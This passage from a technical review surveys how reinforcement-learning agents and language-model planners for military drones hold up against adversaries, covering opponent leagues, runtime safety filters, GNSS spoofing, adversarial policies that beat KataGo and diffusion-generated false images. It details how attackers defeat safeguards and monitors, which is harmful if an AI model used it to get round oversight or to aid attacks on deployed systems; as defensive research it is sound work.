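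For large problems, researchers estimate how exploitable a policy is as Jiang did, by freezing the policy and training a new opponent against it. That opponent may miss the best attack, so a low estimate can mean either that the agent is robust or that the opponent was trained too little.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) reports strong evidence that training against learned opponents reduces exploitability. It studies teams that must share a resource fairly when a selfish member tries to take too much. An unprotected team has an exploitability score of 6. Teams trained against a fixed, always-greedy adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24, while teams trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. Because the fixed adversary never changed its behavior, teams couldn't learn from it when resistance was worthwhile. Jiang, by contrast, found no clear advantage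 for self-play in the 25-aircraft task within a limited training budget.

### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population of learning opponents is the league that trained AlphaStar. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of 12 learning agents. Three main agents, one for each playable race, trained to beat every opponent and practised most against those that were hardest for them to beat. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The training system periodically reset the exploiters so that they would find new weaknesses instead of becoming good all-round players. It also kept frozen copies of agents as they trained, and by the end the league had almost 900 players.

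Smaller experiments tested parts of this design. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating against a set of test opponents from 1,540 to 1,824. A player with that lead would be expected to win about 84% of games against the lower-rated one. Agents trained by simple self-play reached nearly the same rating as those trained on a mix of self-play and prioritised past opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but they forgot more. On average, they won 46% of games against the past version they found hardest to beat, compared with 71% for agents trained on the mix.

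The final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's public server. They played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how well people could exploit the agents through repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, could still spot some weaknesses. An opponent who faced the same military planner every week would have more chance to find and exploit such weaknesses than strangers on a game server did. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

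AlphaStar's agents also began by imitating recorded human games, and training penalised them for departing from human play. DeepMind says that without such human data they would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies. Few developers of military planning agents will have a comparable archive of how real opponents jam, deceive and adapt.

The training required a lot of computation. Each of the 12 agents used 32 specialised chips for 44 days, or about 16,900 chip-days in total. PSRO also requires computing a payoff table, which has Kⁿ entries for n players with K policies each. With ten policies each, the table has 100 entries for two players and 100,000 for five, and each entry requires many simulated games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aim to reduce the amount of simulation.

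### Opponents with the same blind spots

A large population of training opponents can still lack variety. Its members usually share a simulator, a reward and a network design, and many descend from the same early policies. If none of them learns a particular tactic, the agent never has to defend against it in training. Even superhuman Go programs trained by self-play have lost to opponents that researchers trained specifically to exploit them.

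In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play the two-player card game Exploding Kittens, mainly against saved copies of themselves and a pool of fixed opponents. The study compared two training recipes that differed only in whether at least 40% of games had to be against the fixed opponents. Two language models not used in training won 14.8% of their games against agents trained without this requirement and 7.3% against agents trained with it.

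Yet the agents with the requirement did badly in a tournament among the 20 best trained agents, where their average place was 17.7, compared with 14 for agents without it. A developer who picked the tournament winner would have passed over the training method that did best against outsiders. The agents also couldn't be ranked simply by strength, because in 15% of all possible trios, the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first.

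The experiment was small and its outside opponents were weak. One of the language models did no better than chance against a player that moved at random, and Ananda Kumar had only one random seed per recipe. Still, *PillagerBench* (2025) reports a similar effect in Minecraft. After 20 consecutive games against an identical copy, a language-model agent had specialised against its own strategies, and it did worse against different opponents in a scenario where the opponent's strategy mattered. Both results favour keeping some scripted and independently built opponents in the population, even if the agent can already beat most of them.

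### When the simulated enemy is wrong

More training can't correct a false assumption about what the enemy is able to do. Suppose the opponent in the corridor game has two jammers and covers both corridors. Always flying B would return 40, while the one-in-three mixture would average (20 + 40 + 40)/3, or about 33. Because every simulated opponent could jam only one corridor, the agent would have learned the wrong strategy even if the population had reached an exact equilibrium.

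Many of these methods also assume that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A real jammer operator may care more about saving power or staying hidden than about spoiling a survey. The guarantee of 60 would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the opponent's motives. But the aircraft might accept a lower return on many flights to guard against choices this operator would never make.

### Checking language models' plans against simulated opponents

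Simulated opponents can also test a finished plan without training the planner. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *IFPV* with military plans written by language models. In their system, one language-model agent proposes routes, a second estimates how each would turn out, and a third writes a timed plan for several aircraft. A rule-based check sends back any plan that breaks physical or resource limits. The simulator then carries out the plan exactly as written while an opponent reacts to it. The opponent uses a smaller language model trained on simulator records to predict where the aircraft will go next.

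In the main result, the full system's plans succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a single language model writing the plan in one step. That comparison used the simplest opponent, which makes no predictions. In a separate experiment against the predicting opponent, the success rates were 61% for the system and 49% for the best single model.

Huang and colleagues also ran other models' plans against different opponents. The table gives the percentage of successful runs in the easier of two settings.

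| Model that wrote the plans | Simplest opponent | General language model as opponent | Predicting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7 | 67 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 100 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 53 | 44 |

The general language model, GLM-5, was never a tougher opponent than the simplest one in either setting. Qwen's plans nearly always failed against the simplest opponent but succeeded two times in three against GLM-5. A developer who tested only against GLM-5 would have approved very poor plans.

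Huang and colleagues report that the predicting opponent increased the average failure rate by 31.8%, but in the eight comparisons they list, the average rises from about 66% to 71.5%, a relative increase of 8%. Prediction also helped the opponent only when it was good. One plan succeeded in 62% of runs against an opponent with no predictor, 90% against one with a predictor trained in the standard way, and 53% against one whose predictor was trained with extra weight on the most important aircraft.

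How hard the opponent searches matters too. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 invented scenarios. The planning side won 46 of them when the opponent drew one random reply and 41 when it picked the best of eight. A related measure of the planner's advantage was still falling at 16 replies, so a win against a brief search may not hold against a longer one. Even when it searched, the opponent scored its replies without considering the other side's plan, so it wasn't looking for faults in that particular plan. The tests used simple random planners and no language model.

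A simulated win shows that a plan works under the simulator's rules against the replies the opponent tried. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they can't reveal enemy behaviour that the simulator leaves out. Huang and colleagues' simulator is two-dimensional, and they leave complex terrain and the detection of deception to future work. Their plans also weren't revised during a run, so the results don't show how well a planner would adapt once its plan began to fail. Simulators can also contain errors. Vidra and colleagues discovered during development that a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed had no effect on the plans. A simulated loss is often more useful than a win because it gives reviewers a specific failure to examine, so they can judge whether the fault lies in the plan or in the simulator.

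## The case for protecting the agent while it runs

No training set covers everything an opponent might do in a war, so some engineers want safety to depend on something other than training. A rule such as "always keep enough battery to reach land" makes sense whatever the opponent does. The software that enforces it can be small, and engineers can check it separately from the neural network that plans the survey.

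*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, divides the control system in two. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action. A runtime safeguard lets the action through if it is safe and changes it if it isn't. The safeguard only has to keep the system safe, so it is generally easier to verify than the primary controller. Engineers also don't have to verify the safeguard again each time they retrain the primary controller, which matters if they retrain it weekly during a war.

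Testing the policy alone would take far too long. Civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" when it happens about once in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less often than that, a developer would need to fly it for about 3 billion hours without a failure.

The tutorial's main example is a system that protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

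A safeguard has to act before the agent breaks a rule. A survey aircraft with 30 minutes of battery left, 40 minutes from land, is still flying normally, but no action can save it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the safe set, the smaller group of states from which the aircraft can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. Finding that set requires a model of how the aircraft moves, and the safety guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs too much from the model. Hobbs and colleagues also say that a safeguard should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

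### Cleaning up the inputs

The simplest safeguards filter sensor readings before they reach the policy. Suppose the survey aircraft flies at 20 metres per second and receives one position reading a second. If a filter averages the last three readings, a single reading that is wrong by 300 metres shifts the result by 100 metres, but the average lags 20 metres behind the aircraft. A median of the last five readings ignores one or two false ones, but lags by 40 metres. Neither filter corrects an error that shifts every reading by the same amount.

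Other defences include outlier clipping, which pulls unusual values back towards the recent range, and a detector that replaces suspicious readings with the last one it accepted.

RoAd-RL, a June 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues, tested these defences on agents trained with three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) in two simple environments, the moon landing and a driving task. Six agents, four attack settings and eight defence settings (both including "none") gave 192 combinations, each run for 600 episodes. The table gives scores for three of them under attack. A score of 1 equals the agent's return with no attack and no defence.

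| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of three | Median of five | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN, one-step attack | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| Landing, SAC, ten-step attack | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Driving, SAC, ten-step attack | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

On the landing task, clipping and the detector did far more harm than the attacks. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to distortions from defences that depend on earlier observations. A lander changes speed sharply when it fires its engine, so a correct reading can look like an outlier. If the detector rejects that reading, the policy acts on an old one while the lander keeps moving.

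Averaging did better, raising the scores of the DQN and SAC landers in five of six cases, although only one gain was larger than 0.04. But it nearly halved the score of the SAC driving agent, which the attacks had hardly affected. The benchmark's summary that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance" is therefore too strong. The attacks also used knowledge of the policy but not of the defence, so an attacker who accounted for the averaging might do more damage.

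### Replacing an unsafe action

A safeguard can instead check what the policy proposes to do. Many such filters use a barrier function h(s), which is positive when the state s is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter solves

min over a of ‖a − a_policy‖², subject to h(s′) ≥ (1 − λ)h(s)

where a_policy is the proposed action, s′ is the predicted next state, and λ is between 0 and 1. If the proposed action meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the closest action that does.

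Let h be the survey aircraft's distance from a restricted zone, with λ = 0.2 and one check a second. At 500 metres, the aircraft may come up to 100 metres closer in the next second, so it can fly straight at the zone at 20 metres per second. At that speed, the filter first intervenes at 100 metres. At 50 metres, the aircraft may come only 10 metres closer, so the filter has to turn it partly away. If the aircraft needs more than 100 metres to turn, the designers chose the wrong barrier function.

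### Correcting the traffic picture

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Alex Zongo and Peng Wei, July 2026) compares an action filter with a filter that changes what the policy observes. In each run, about 65 simulated delivery drones flew along crossing and merging routes. Every second, each drone's policy chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Two drones within 100 metres of each other counted as a near collision. The policy had trained only with accurate positions.

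The drones then received the degraded observation

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

where s is the true traffic state and R is the degradation level, which ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The false state ξ could be wrong by up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction and 2 metres per second in speed, and the simulated attacker chose it to hide danger.

Both filters first work out the most dangerous traffic picture consistent with the reports, given an assumed maximum level R_max. At R_max = 0.7, this moves each of two drones up to 42 metres towards the other in each direction. The action filter then tests the three speed choices against a barrier condition in that picture and selects the permitted one closest to the policy's choice. The observation filter passes the picture to the policy, which chooses the speed itself.

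The action filter made no measurable difference to safety. The observation filter, with R_max = 0.7, cut near collisions by about 90% on average. The table shows near collisions per run, averaged over 100 runs.

| Degradation level R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each part plans. The barrier condition covers only the next second, while the policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over a longer period. Overriding single steps broke up those sequences. With R_max = 1 and little degradation, the action filter overrode nearly every decision and still prevented no more near collisions. The filter used a hand-written condition added after training, with only three actions to choose from,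 so this result doesn't show that action filters fail in general.

Action filtering's one remaining advantage is that engineers can prove its output meets the stated condition whatever the policy does. A regulator may require such a proof. But the check allowed only for the drone's own change of speed over one second, and the experiment shows that proving this condition is met may give little assurance against collisions.

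When GNSS was accurate, near collisions rose from about 2 to 8 in 100 runs with the observation filter on. The count is small, but the rise is a plausible effect of reacting to danger that isn't there. Whether to leave the filter on depends on p, the probability of interference, as the choice between the two survey routes did. If every degraded run has R = 0.25, the filter prevents an average of 0.17 near collisions per degraded run and adds 0.06 per clean run, so it reduces near collisions overall when p is above 0.06/0.23, or about 26%. If every degraded run has R = 1, the threshold is about 9%.

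Designers also have to set R_max well, because at R_max = 0.1 the filter gave little protection once the true level reached 0.25. The method assumes correct headings. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that an attacker who falsified headings might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing. They didn't measure how much the extra caution slows traffic.

### Switching between policies

No single robust policy is best against every attack, so Panda and Guo (2025) gave a simulated drone five policies in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*. One was trained normally, and the other four were trained with a disturber that contributed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of every action.

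A method called discounted Thompson sampling chooses which policy flies the drone. It keeps a running count of each policy's successes and failures. Before each decision, it draws a random number for every policy from a distribution centred on that policy's success rate, and picks the policy with the highest number. The distribution is wide for a policy with few recent results, so the method keeps trying alternatives. After each result, it multiplies all the old counts by 0.8 before adding the new one. A result from ten steps ago has 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the weight of a new one, so the choice can adapt as the attack changes.

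The policies trained with one moving obstacle, and the tests used four. Panda and Guo report that, under strong attacks on the drone's observations, the switching system earned about 50% more reward on average. It also produced about 5% more conflict-free paths than adversarial training and 10% more than another robust method, though the number of conflicts varied less with adversarial training. When a small false offset shifted the drone's position at every step, the switching system stayed close to its intended path, while the fixed robust policies overcorrected. Other switching rules earned about the same reward, which suggests that much of the gain in reward comes from having several policies available.

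The weak point is how the system measures success. A policy scores well if its estimates of future reward under attack stay close to estimates made from accurate observations, which an aircraft under attack doesn't have. Panda and Guo trained the switching rule beforehand on simulated attacks of increasing strength. A real aircraft would need some other sign of success, such as agreement between its camera and GNSS.

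The paper's theory is more limited than the title suggests. It assumes that the attack stays the same for long periods and that at least one of the policies copes with it. The paper also claims to prove that the system is "antifragile", meaning that its performance improves under attack. But the proof shows only that performance stays above a rising lower bound, and performance can fall while staying above such a bound.

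### Repairing the planner's model

If none of the stored policies suits the new conditions, the agent needs a new plan. Replanning alone can fail repeatedly when the planner's model of the world is out of date. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested a planner called HYDRA that also corrects its model, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2024). HYDRA uses a written model of objects, actions and their effects instead of a neural network.

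The planner makes a plan and predicts how the mission will end. After the mission, it adds up the weighted differences between the predicted and actual outcomes, with a large weight on lost aircraft. If the total is above a threshold, it changes one value in its model by a fixed step, reruns the plan in the changed model, and keeps the change if the prediction moves closer to what happened. It repeats this until the total is below the threshold, then uses the repaired model to plan the next mission.

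Suppose the survey aircraft lands with 15% of its battery left instead of the predicted 40%. A stronger headwind might explain the difference, and so might a smaller battery. Both explanations fit the evidence, but they lead to different plans on a calm day.

Chao and colleagues simulated strike missions against a defended ground target. In each campaign of 20 missions, one condition changed partway through without warning. The table shows results, as percentages, from the more realistic of two simulators after three kinds of change. False alarms are missions before the change in which HYDRA wrongly detected one.

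| Change | Objective achieved, fixed model | Objective achieved, HYDRA | Aircraft surviving, fixed model | Aircraft surviving, HYDRA | False alarms, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-range defences | 0 | 9 | 0 | 64 | 22 |
| Tougher target | 0 | 64 | 100 | 93 | 17 |
| Severe weather | 0 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

HYDRA detected at least 94% of the changes, but its recovery was uneven. After the defences gained range, it saved many aircraft but seldom achieved the objective. False alarms also reduced its success before any change had occurred. The fixed planner achieved the objective in every one of these missions, while HYDRA achieved it in 78% in the first row and 83% in the second, and these shortfalls exactly match its false-alarm rates. In another test, a news report revealed a protected object near the target. The fixed planner still destroyed the object in every mission, while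 HYDRA mostly called off the attack and destroyed the object in 5% of missions.

These changes were new to the planner but not to its designers, who chose by hand which values the search could alter. In the simpler simulator, four of the six kinds of change had a matching value. The other two involved enemy aircraft, and HYDRA often accounted for the losses by increasing the modelled range of the ground defences. The new plans still avoided the danger, because either explanation led the aircraft to fly elsewhere. This was fortunate, since a wrong explanation could just as easily send the next mission into danger.

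Repair also takes place after a mission, so a survey aircraft over the sea must complete its first mission under new conditions with the old model. Chao and colleagues leave repair during a mission to future work. Computing time may not be the main obstacle, since repairs in the simpler simulator took between 7 and 74 seconds on an ordinary computer.

### When the safeguard has false information

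Critics of runtime safeguards point out that a filter depends on sensors too. If a spoofed signal makes the survey aircraft appear to be two kilometres from a restricted zone it is about to enter, the barrier condition holds for the false position and the filter does nothing, even though the proof behind it is correct.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that does not rely on any single sensor. It assumes that at most a set number of sensors give false readings, without knowing which. For every combination of sensors that could all be free of false readings, it checks whether their recent readings are consistent, given the aircraft's commands and a limit on ordinary noise. Each combination that passes gives a possible state. The filter then finds the action closest to the planned one that is safe in all these states.

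With three independent sources and at most one false, the filter can use two that agree and reject the third if it differs. With only two, it has to keep both answers. If GNSS puts the survey aircraft 800 metres from the zone and the camera puts it 90 metres away, the aircraft must fly as if it were 90 metres away. In hardware tests, this method kept a drone safe during a sensor attack that had otherwise caused unsafe flight. The tests gave the filter two copies of each position and velocity measurement, but two GNSS receivers on a real aircraft would be a poor substitute for independent sources, since one false signal can make both wrong.

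Sometimes no action is safe in every state the aircraft might be in. One sensor might place it at a bend where it must turn left, while another places it at a bend where it must turn right. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks leave a system at risk whatever it does. In those cases, their drone received a command to stop moving, which works if it can hover. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying to stay up, and a command to return home helps only if the aircraft knows where home is and has enough battery to get there. The F-16 system had an easier problem because the danger was the ground, and pulling up took the aircraft away from it.

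### Combining safeguards with training

Supporters of safeguards can reply that a policy can train with the filter in place and learn to work with it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a policy, used with the same filter, performs as well in the long run as one trained with the safety rules in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and operation so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. If the filter finds no safe action close to the proposed one, a separately learned fallback policy takes over. Zongo and Wei applied their action filter only after training, so it had neither advantage.

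A direct comparison in *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) supports the combination but also reveals a risk. Simulated agents had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. An agent with ordinary training succeeded in 51.4% of them without a filter. An agent trained with a filter, and penalized whenever the filter had to correct it, succeeded in 99.0% with the filter running and 92.7% without it. A third agent, trained with the filter but without the penalty, succeeded in 98.8% with the filter running but only 38.7% without it, which was worse than the agent with ordinary training. Its training had never penalized it for proposing unsafe actions, so it kept proposing them. Developers who expect a filter to lose its sensors in the field should therefore include the penalty. The experiment had no attacker and didn't test the agent with ordinary training alongside a filter,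 so it doesn't show how much a filter alone would help.

The evidence on GNSS interference comes from separate studies of training and filtering. Zongo and colleagues trained a policy against false observations in much the same simulated airspace. It had almost no near collisions when up to 35% of observations were false. At 95%, it had about 5 per run, compared with 18 for the ordinary policy. These figures can't be compared with those for the observation filter because the interference differs. In the training study, each observation was randomly either accurate or fully false, while the filter study blended a false state into every observation. The ordinary policy had 18 near collisions per run at R = 0.95 in the training study and 0.67 at R = 1 in the filter study.

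Zongo and Wei expect the two methods to complement each other, because robust training improves the response to danger and the filter makes hidden danger visible. But robust training penalises the policy for changing its action when the observed traffic shifts, within set limits, to look more dangerous, and the filter makes the same kind of shift in order to change the action. A policy that has learned to ignore such shifts might therefore respond less to the filter's warnings. Running the robust policy with and without the filter, under the same interference, would settle this, but Zongo and Wei leave that test to future work.

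## Does the training hold against attacks it did not include?

Researchers who train a robust agent usually also choose the attacks they test it on, as Zongo and Wei did with their false traffic positions. An opponent in the field has good reason to pick an attack the developers left out.

Supporters of worst-case training expect an agent to cope with any attack inside its threat model, including attacks it never met in training, but make no claim about attacks outside it. Supporters of varied training expect a new attack to reduce performance gradually, as any other unfamiliar condition would. If training against learning opponents works as hoped, those opponents will already have exposed the weaknesses that are easy to find, and a new attacker will need a lot of effort to find another. Engineers who rely on runtime safeguards expect their rules to hold against any attack, as long as the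 safeguard's own sensors and model are accurate.

The clearest test comes from the board game Go, where players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and searches ahead through possible continuations before each move. It is far stronger than human players. The world's top-ranked player beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

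Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It had grey-box access, meaning it could get the KataGo network's output for any position but couldn't read the numbers inside the network. The attacker practised first against old, weak versions of KataGo, then against newer ones, and finally against versions that searched further ahead. When planning its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

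The first attacker needed only about 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of what KataGo's training had taken. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass, and so end the game, too early. The researchers then added a simple runtime safeguard, a hand-written rule against passing too soon. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the guarded program.

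The safeguard therefore worked, but only against the weakness its designers knew about. Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the guarded program, and it learned to exploit KataGo's errors in judging whether large ring-shaped groups of stones are safe. With KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman setting, this attacker won 95.7% of games against the guarded program and 97.3% against the original. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

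The attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific blind spot, not through greater skill. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the stones. A planning agent with a similar flaw would give its operator no warning of failure.

### Three defences against a fresh attacker

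KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions that contained the weakness. By May 2023 the old attacker could no longer beat the updated KataGo if KataGo searched even briefly. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after longer training, along with two other defences. In the second defence, a program and an attacker took turns training for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved program.

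The third defence changed the network's design. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of the board, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The table shows how well attackers performed when trained against each finished defence. "Computing" is the total computation used to train the attacker, as a share of the total used to train the defended program.

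| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
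| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New network design | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row has 10% where Wang and colleagues had 14% because the later study uses a higher estimate of the compute needed to train KataGo. The last figure is so high because the transformer program took only 563 GPU-days to train, while the attacker's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. Adapting the attacker to the new program took only about 410 GPU-days.

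None of the defences held, but two of them made attacks harder. The separate attacker in the table won 81% of games when the nine-round program examined 512 positions but only 4% when it examined 4,096, and training the attacker further had stopped helping. The attack on the original KataGo, by contrast, quickly carried over to deeper search. The nine-round program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended 2022 version when both used equal search.

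Nearly all the successful attackers exploited some form of the ring weakness. The forms look similar to people, and an amateur can defend against all of them in much the same way. After nine rounds, the program had learned to beat each attacker it had met but had not learned a general defense that would have stopped the next one. This is evidence against the hope that a moderate variety of examples will produce general robustness, though Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might.

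It is also evidence against plain self-play, since KataGo's millions of games against itself never fixed the weakness. They name self-play as a likely remaining cause, because training only against opponents with the same habits gives a program little incentive to explore. Larger populations of opponents, such as those built by PSRO, may do better, but nobody has tested them this way in Go.

### Later tests in Go and poker

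*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. The mixed network judges rings better, but the result is less encouraging than it appears because the attacker had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the new network. KataGo's first patch had also almost eliminated this attacker's wins, until retraining the attacker brought them back.

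*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests agents on small versions of poker in which an attacker removes some of their legal actions before they choose. An agent trained with a neural form of fictitious self-play lost 0.13 per hand before the attack, 0.89 when actions were removed at random and 1.89 when the attacker chose which to remove. It did not recover when it continued training under the attack. Removing actions changes the game, as the second jammer did in the corridor game, and an equilibrium strategy is only safe in the game it was computed for.

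### False images that look real

Attacks on sensors raise the same problem. Many defences assume that an attacker can change each number in an observation only slightly. Under a limit of 15/255, for example, an attacker can brighten or darken every pixel by up to about 6% of its full range. This is enough to add visible noise across the whole image, but not to erase a dark figure from a pale road. Erasing the figure requires changing a few pixels by much more than the limit allows, and the result looks like an ordinary picture of an empty road.

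*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds such an attack with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model learns from normal runs what the agent could plausibly observe next. During the attack, a second signal steers the generated image towards one that will make the agent choose a worse action. One version alters the real scene, for example by removing a pedestrian. The other replaces the scene with an invented sequence of events that stays consistent from image to image.

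In Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, an undefended agent scored 34.1 when it was not under attack. An agent protected by DP-DQN, a defence that uses its own diffusion model to clean up images, scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under seven attacks that made small numerical changes to the images. Its score fell to 21.8 when the attacker altered the real scene, and to 10.6 when the attacker invented a scene.

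In a driving simulator, training for small changes may have made an agent more vulnerable to the altered-scene attack. Under that attack, an ordinary agent's score fell from 40.3 to 9.8, while an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty scored 5.4. The penalty-trained agent's weaker driving in normal conditions may explain part of that gap. DP-DQN and another image-cleaning defence scored 18.8 and 20.8 under the same attack, but only 4.8 and 6.2 under the invented-scene attack.

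These experiments assumed a powerful attacker that knew the policy and every defence, had the true state in real time, and could replace the agent's camera image at will. When it could attack only a quarter of the steps, altering the real scene did much less damage in some tasks. In the shooting game Doom, the two image-cleaning defences kept scores at about 65, compared with 75 for an ordinary agent under no attack. The invented-scene attack remained strong under the same limit, but the attacker had to keep supplying false images between the harmful ones to maintain the invented scene.

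The results show that robustness to small numerical changes is poor evidence of robustness to plausible false images. Training on such images might still work, since none of the defended agents had done so. Sun and colleagues also point out that a single true observation can expose the invented-scene attack. For the survey aircraft, that favours an independent check, such as comparing the camera's landmarks with a second sensor, over more training on noisy pictures.

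### What a certified bound guarantees

A certified lower bound is a proven minimum for the agent's expected score under any attack within a stated budget. It offers a way out of the cycle of attack and defence because it covers even attacks nobody has thought of. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) presents a method for certifying such bounds.

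It works by adding random noise to every observation before the policy acts. Suppose the aircraft adds noise with a standard deviation of σ to its reported position. Over many flights, the positions that reach the policy form a cloud around the reported one, and an attacker who shifts the report only moves the centre of the cloud. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the policy receives much the same inputs as before. For an attack of total size ε, the clouds differ by at most

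2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. The result runs from 0, for identical clouds, to 1, for clouds with no overlap.

If the aircraft's return always lies between 0 and 100, its average can fall by at most 100 times this difference. For example, the return might average 80 with 100 metres of added noise.

| Attacker's total budget | Largest difference between clouds | Guaranteed average return |
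|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.20 | 60 |
| 200 m | 0.68 | 12 |
| 400 m | 0.95 | 0 |

At 400 metres the proof guarantees only a score of at least 0, which is the lowest possible score. The agent might still fly well under such an attack, but the proof no longer rules out failure. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee to larger attacks but make the position less accurate on every flight.

The budget covers the whole run and, in the version used here, is the sum of all the shifts. If the aircraft receives one position a second, a steady error of one metre uses up 400 metres of it in less than seven minutes. Li and colleagues calculate the bound as if the attacker used the whole budget on the first observation, an assumption they take from earlier work. They estimate the score from a sample of simulated runs, so the bound holds with 99% confidence, and it applies to the average score rather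 than to any particular flight.

Their version uses a risk-averse score, which gives bad runs extra weight. They tested it on a simulated moon landing, a pole-balancing task and a machine-maintenance problem. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher guarantees than agents trained for the plain average, especially at larger budgets. In the maintenance problem, a cautious agent repairs the machine early, so a small error in the reading is less likely to change its decision. Too much caution lowered the guarantee again, because the agent repaired the machine unnecessarily.

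The moon-landing tests used noise of 0.05 and budgets up to 1. By the formula above, the clouds may differ by 0.95 at a budget of 0.2, so the guarantee is meaningful only for small errors. The photograph with the missing pedestrian is far outside these budgets, and the proof doesn't cover false messages or closed routes. Certification is therefore most useful against sensor errors with a known limit, or after a separate check has rejected large jumps.

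### How far the Go results apply to military systems

Go favours the attacker in ways that a military mission does not. Wang and colleagues could practise at length against a frozen copy of KataGo, under rules they could simulate exactly, and losing a game did them no harm. A field opponent may have no copy of the planning agent and only a rough simulation of its sensors and surroundings. Each failed attempt also gives the defender a recording to train on, and the Go studies found that defending against a known, fixed attack takes few resources.

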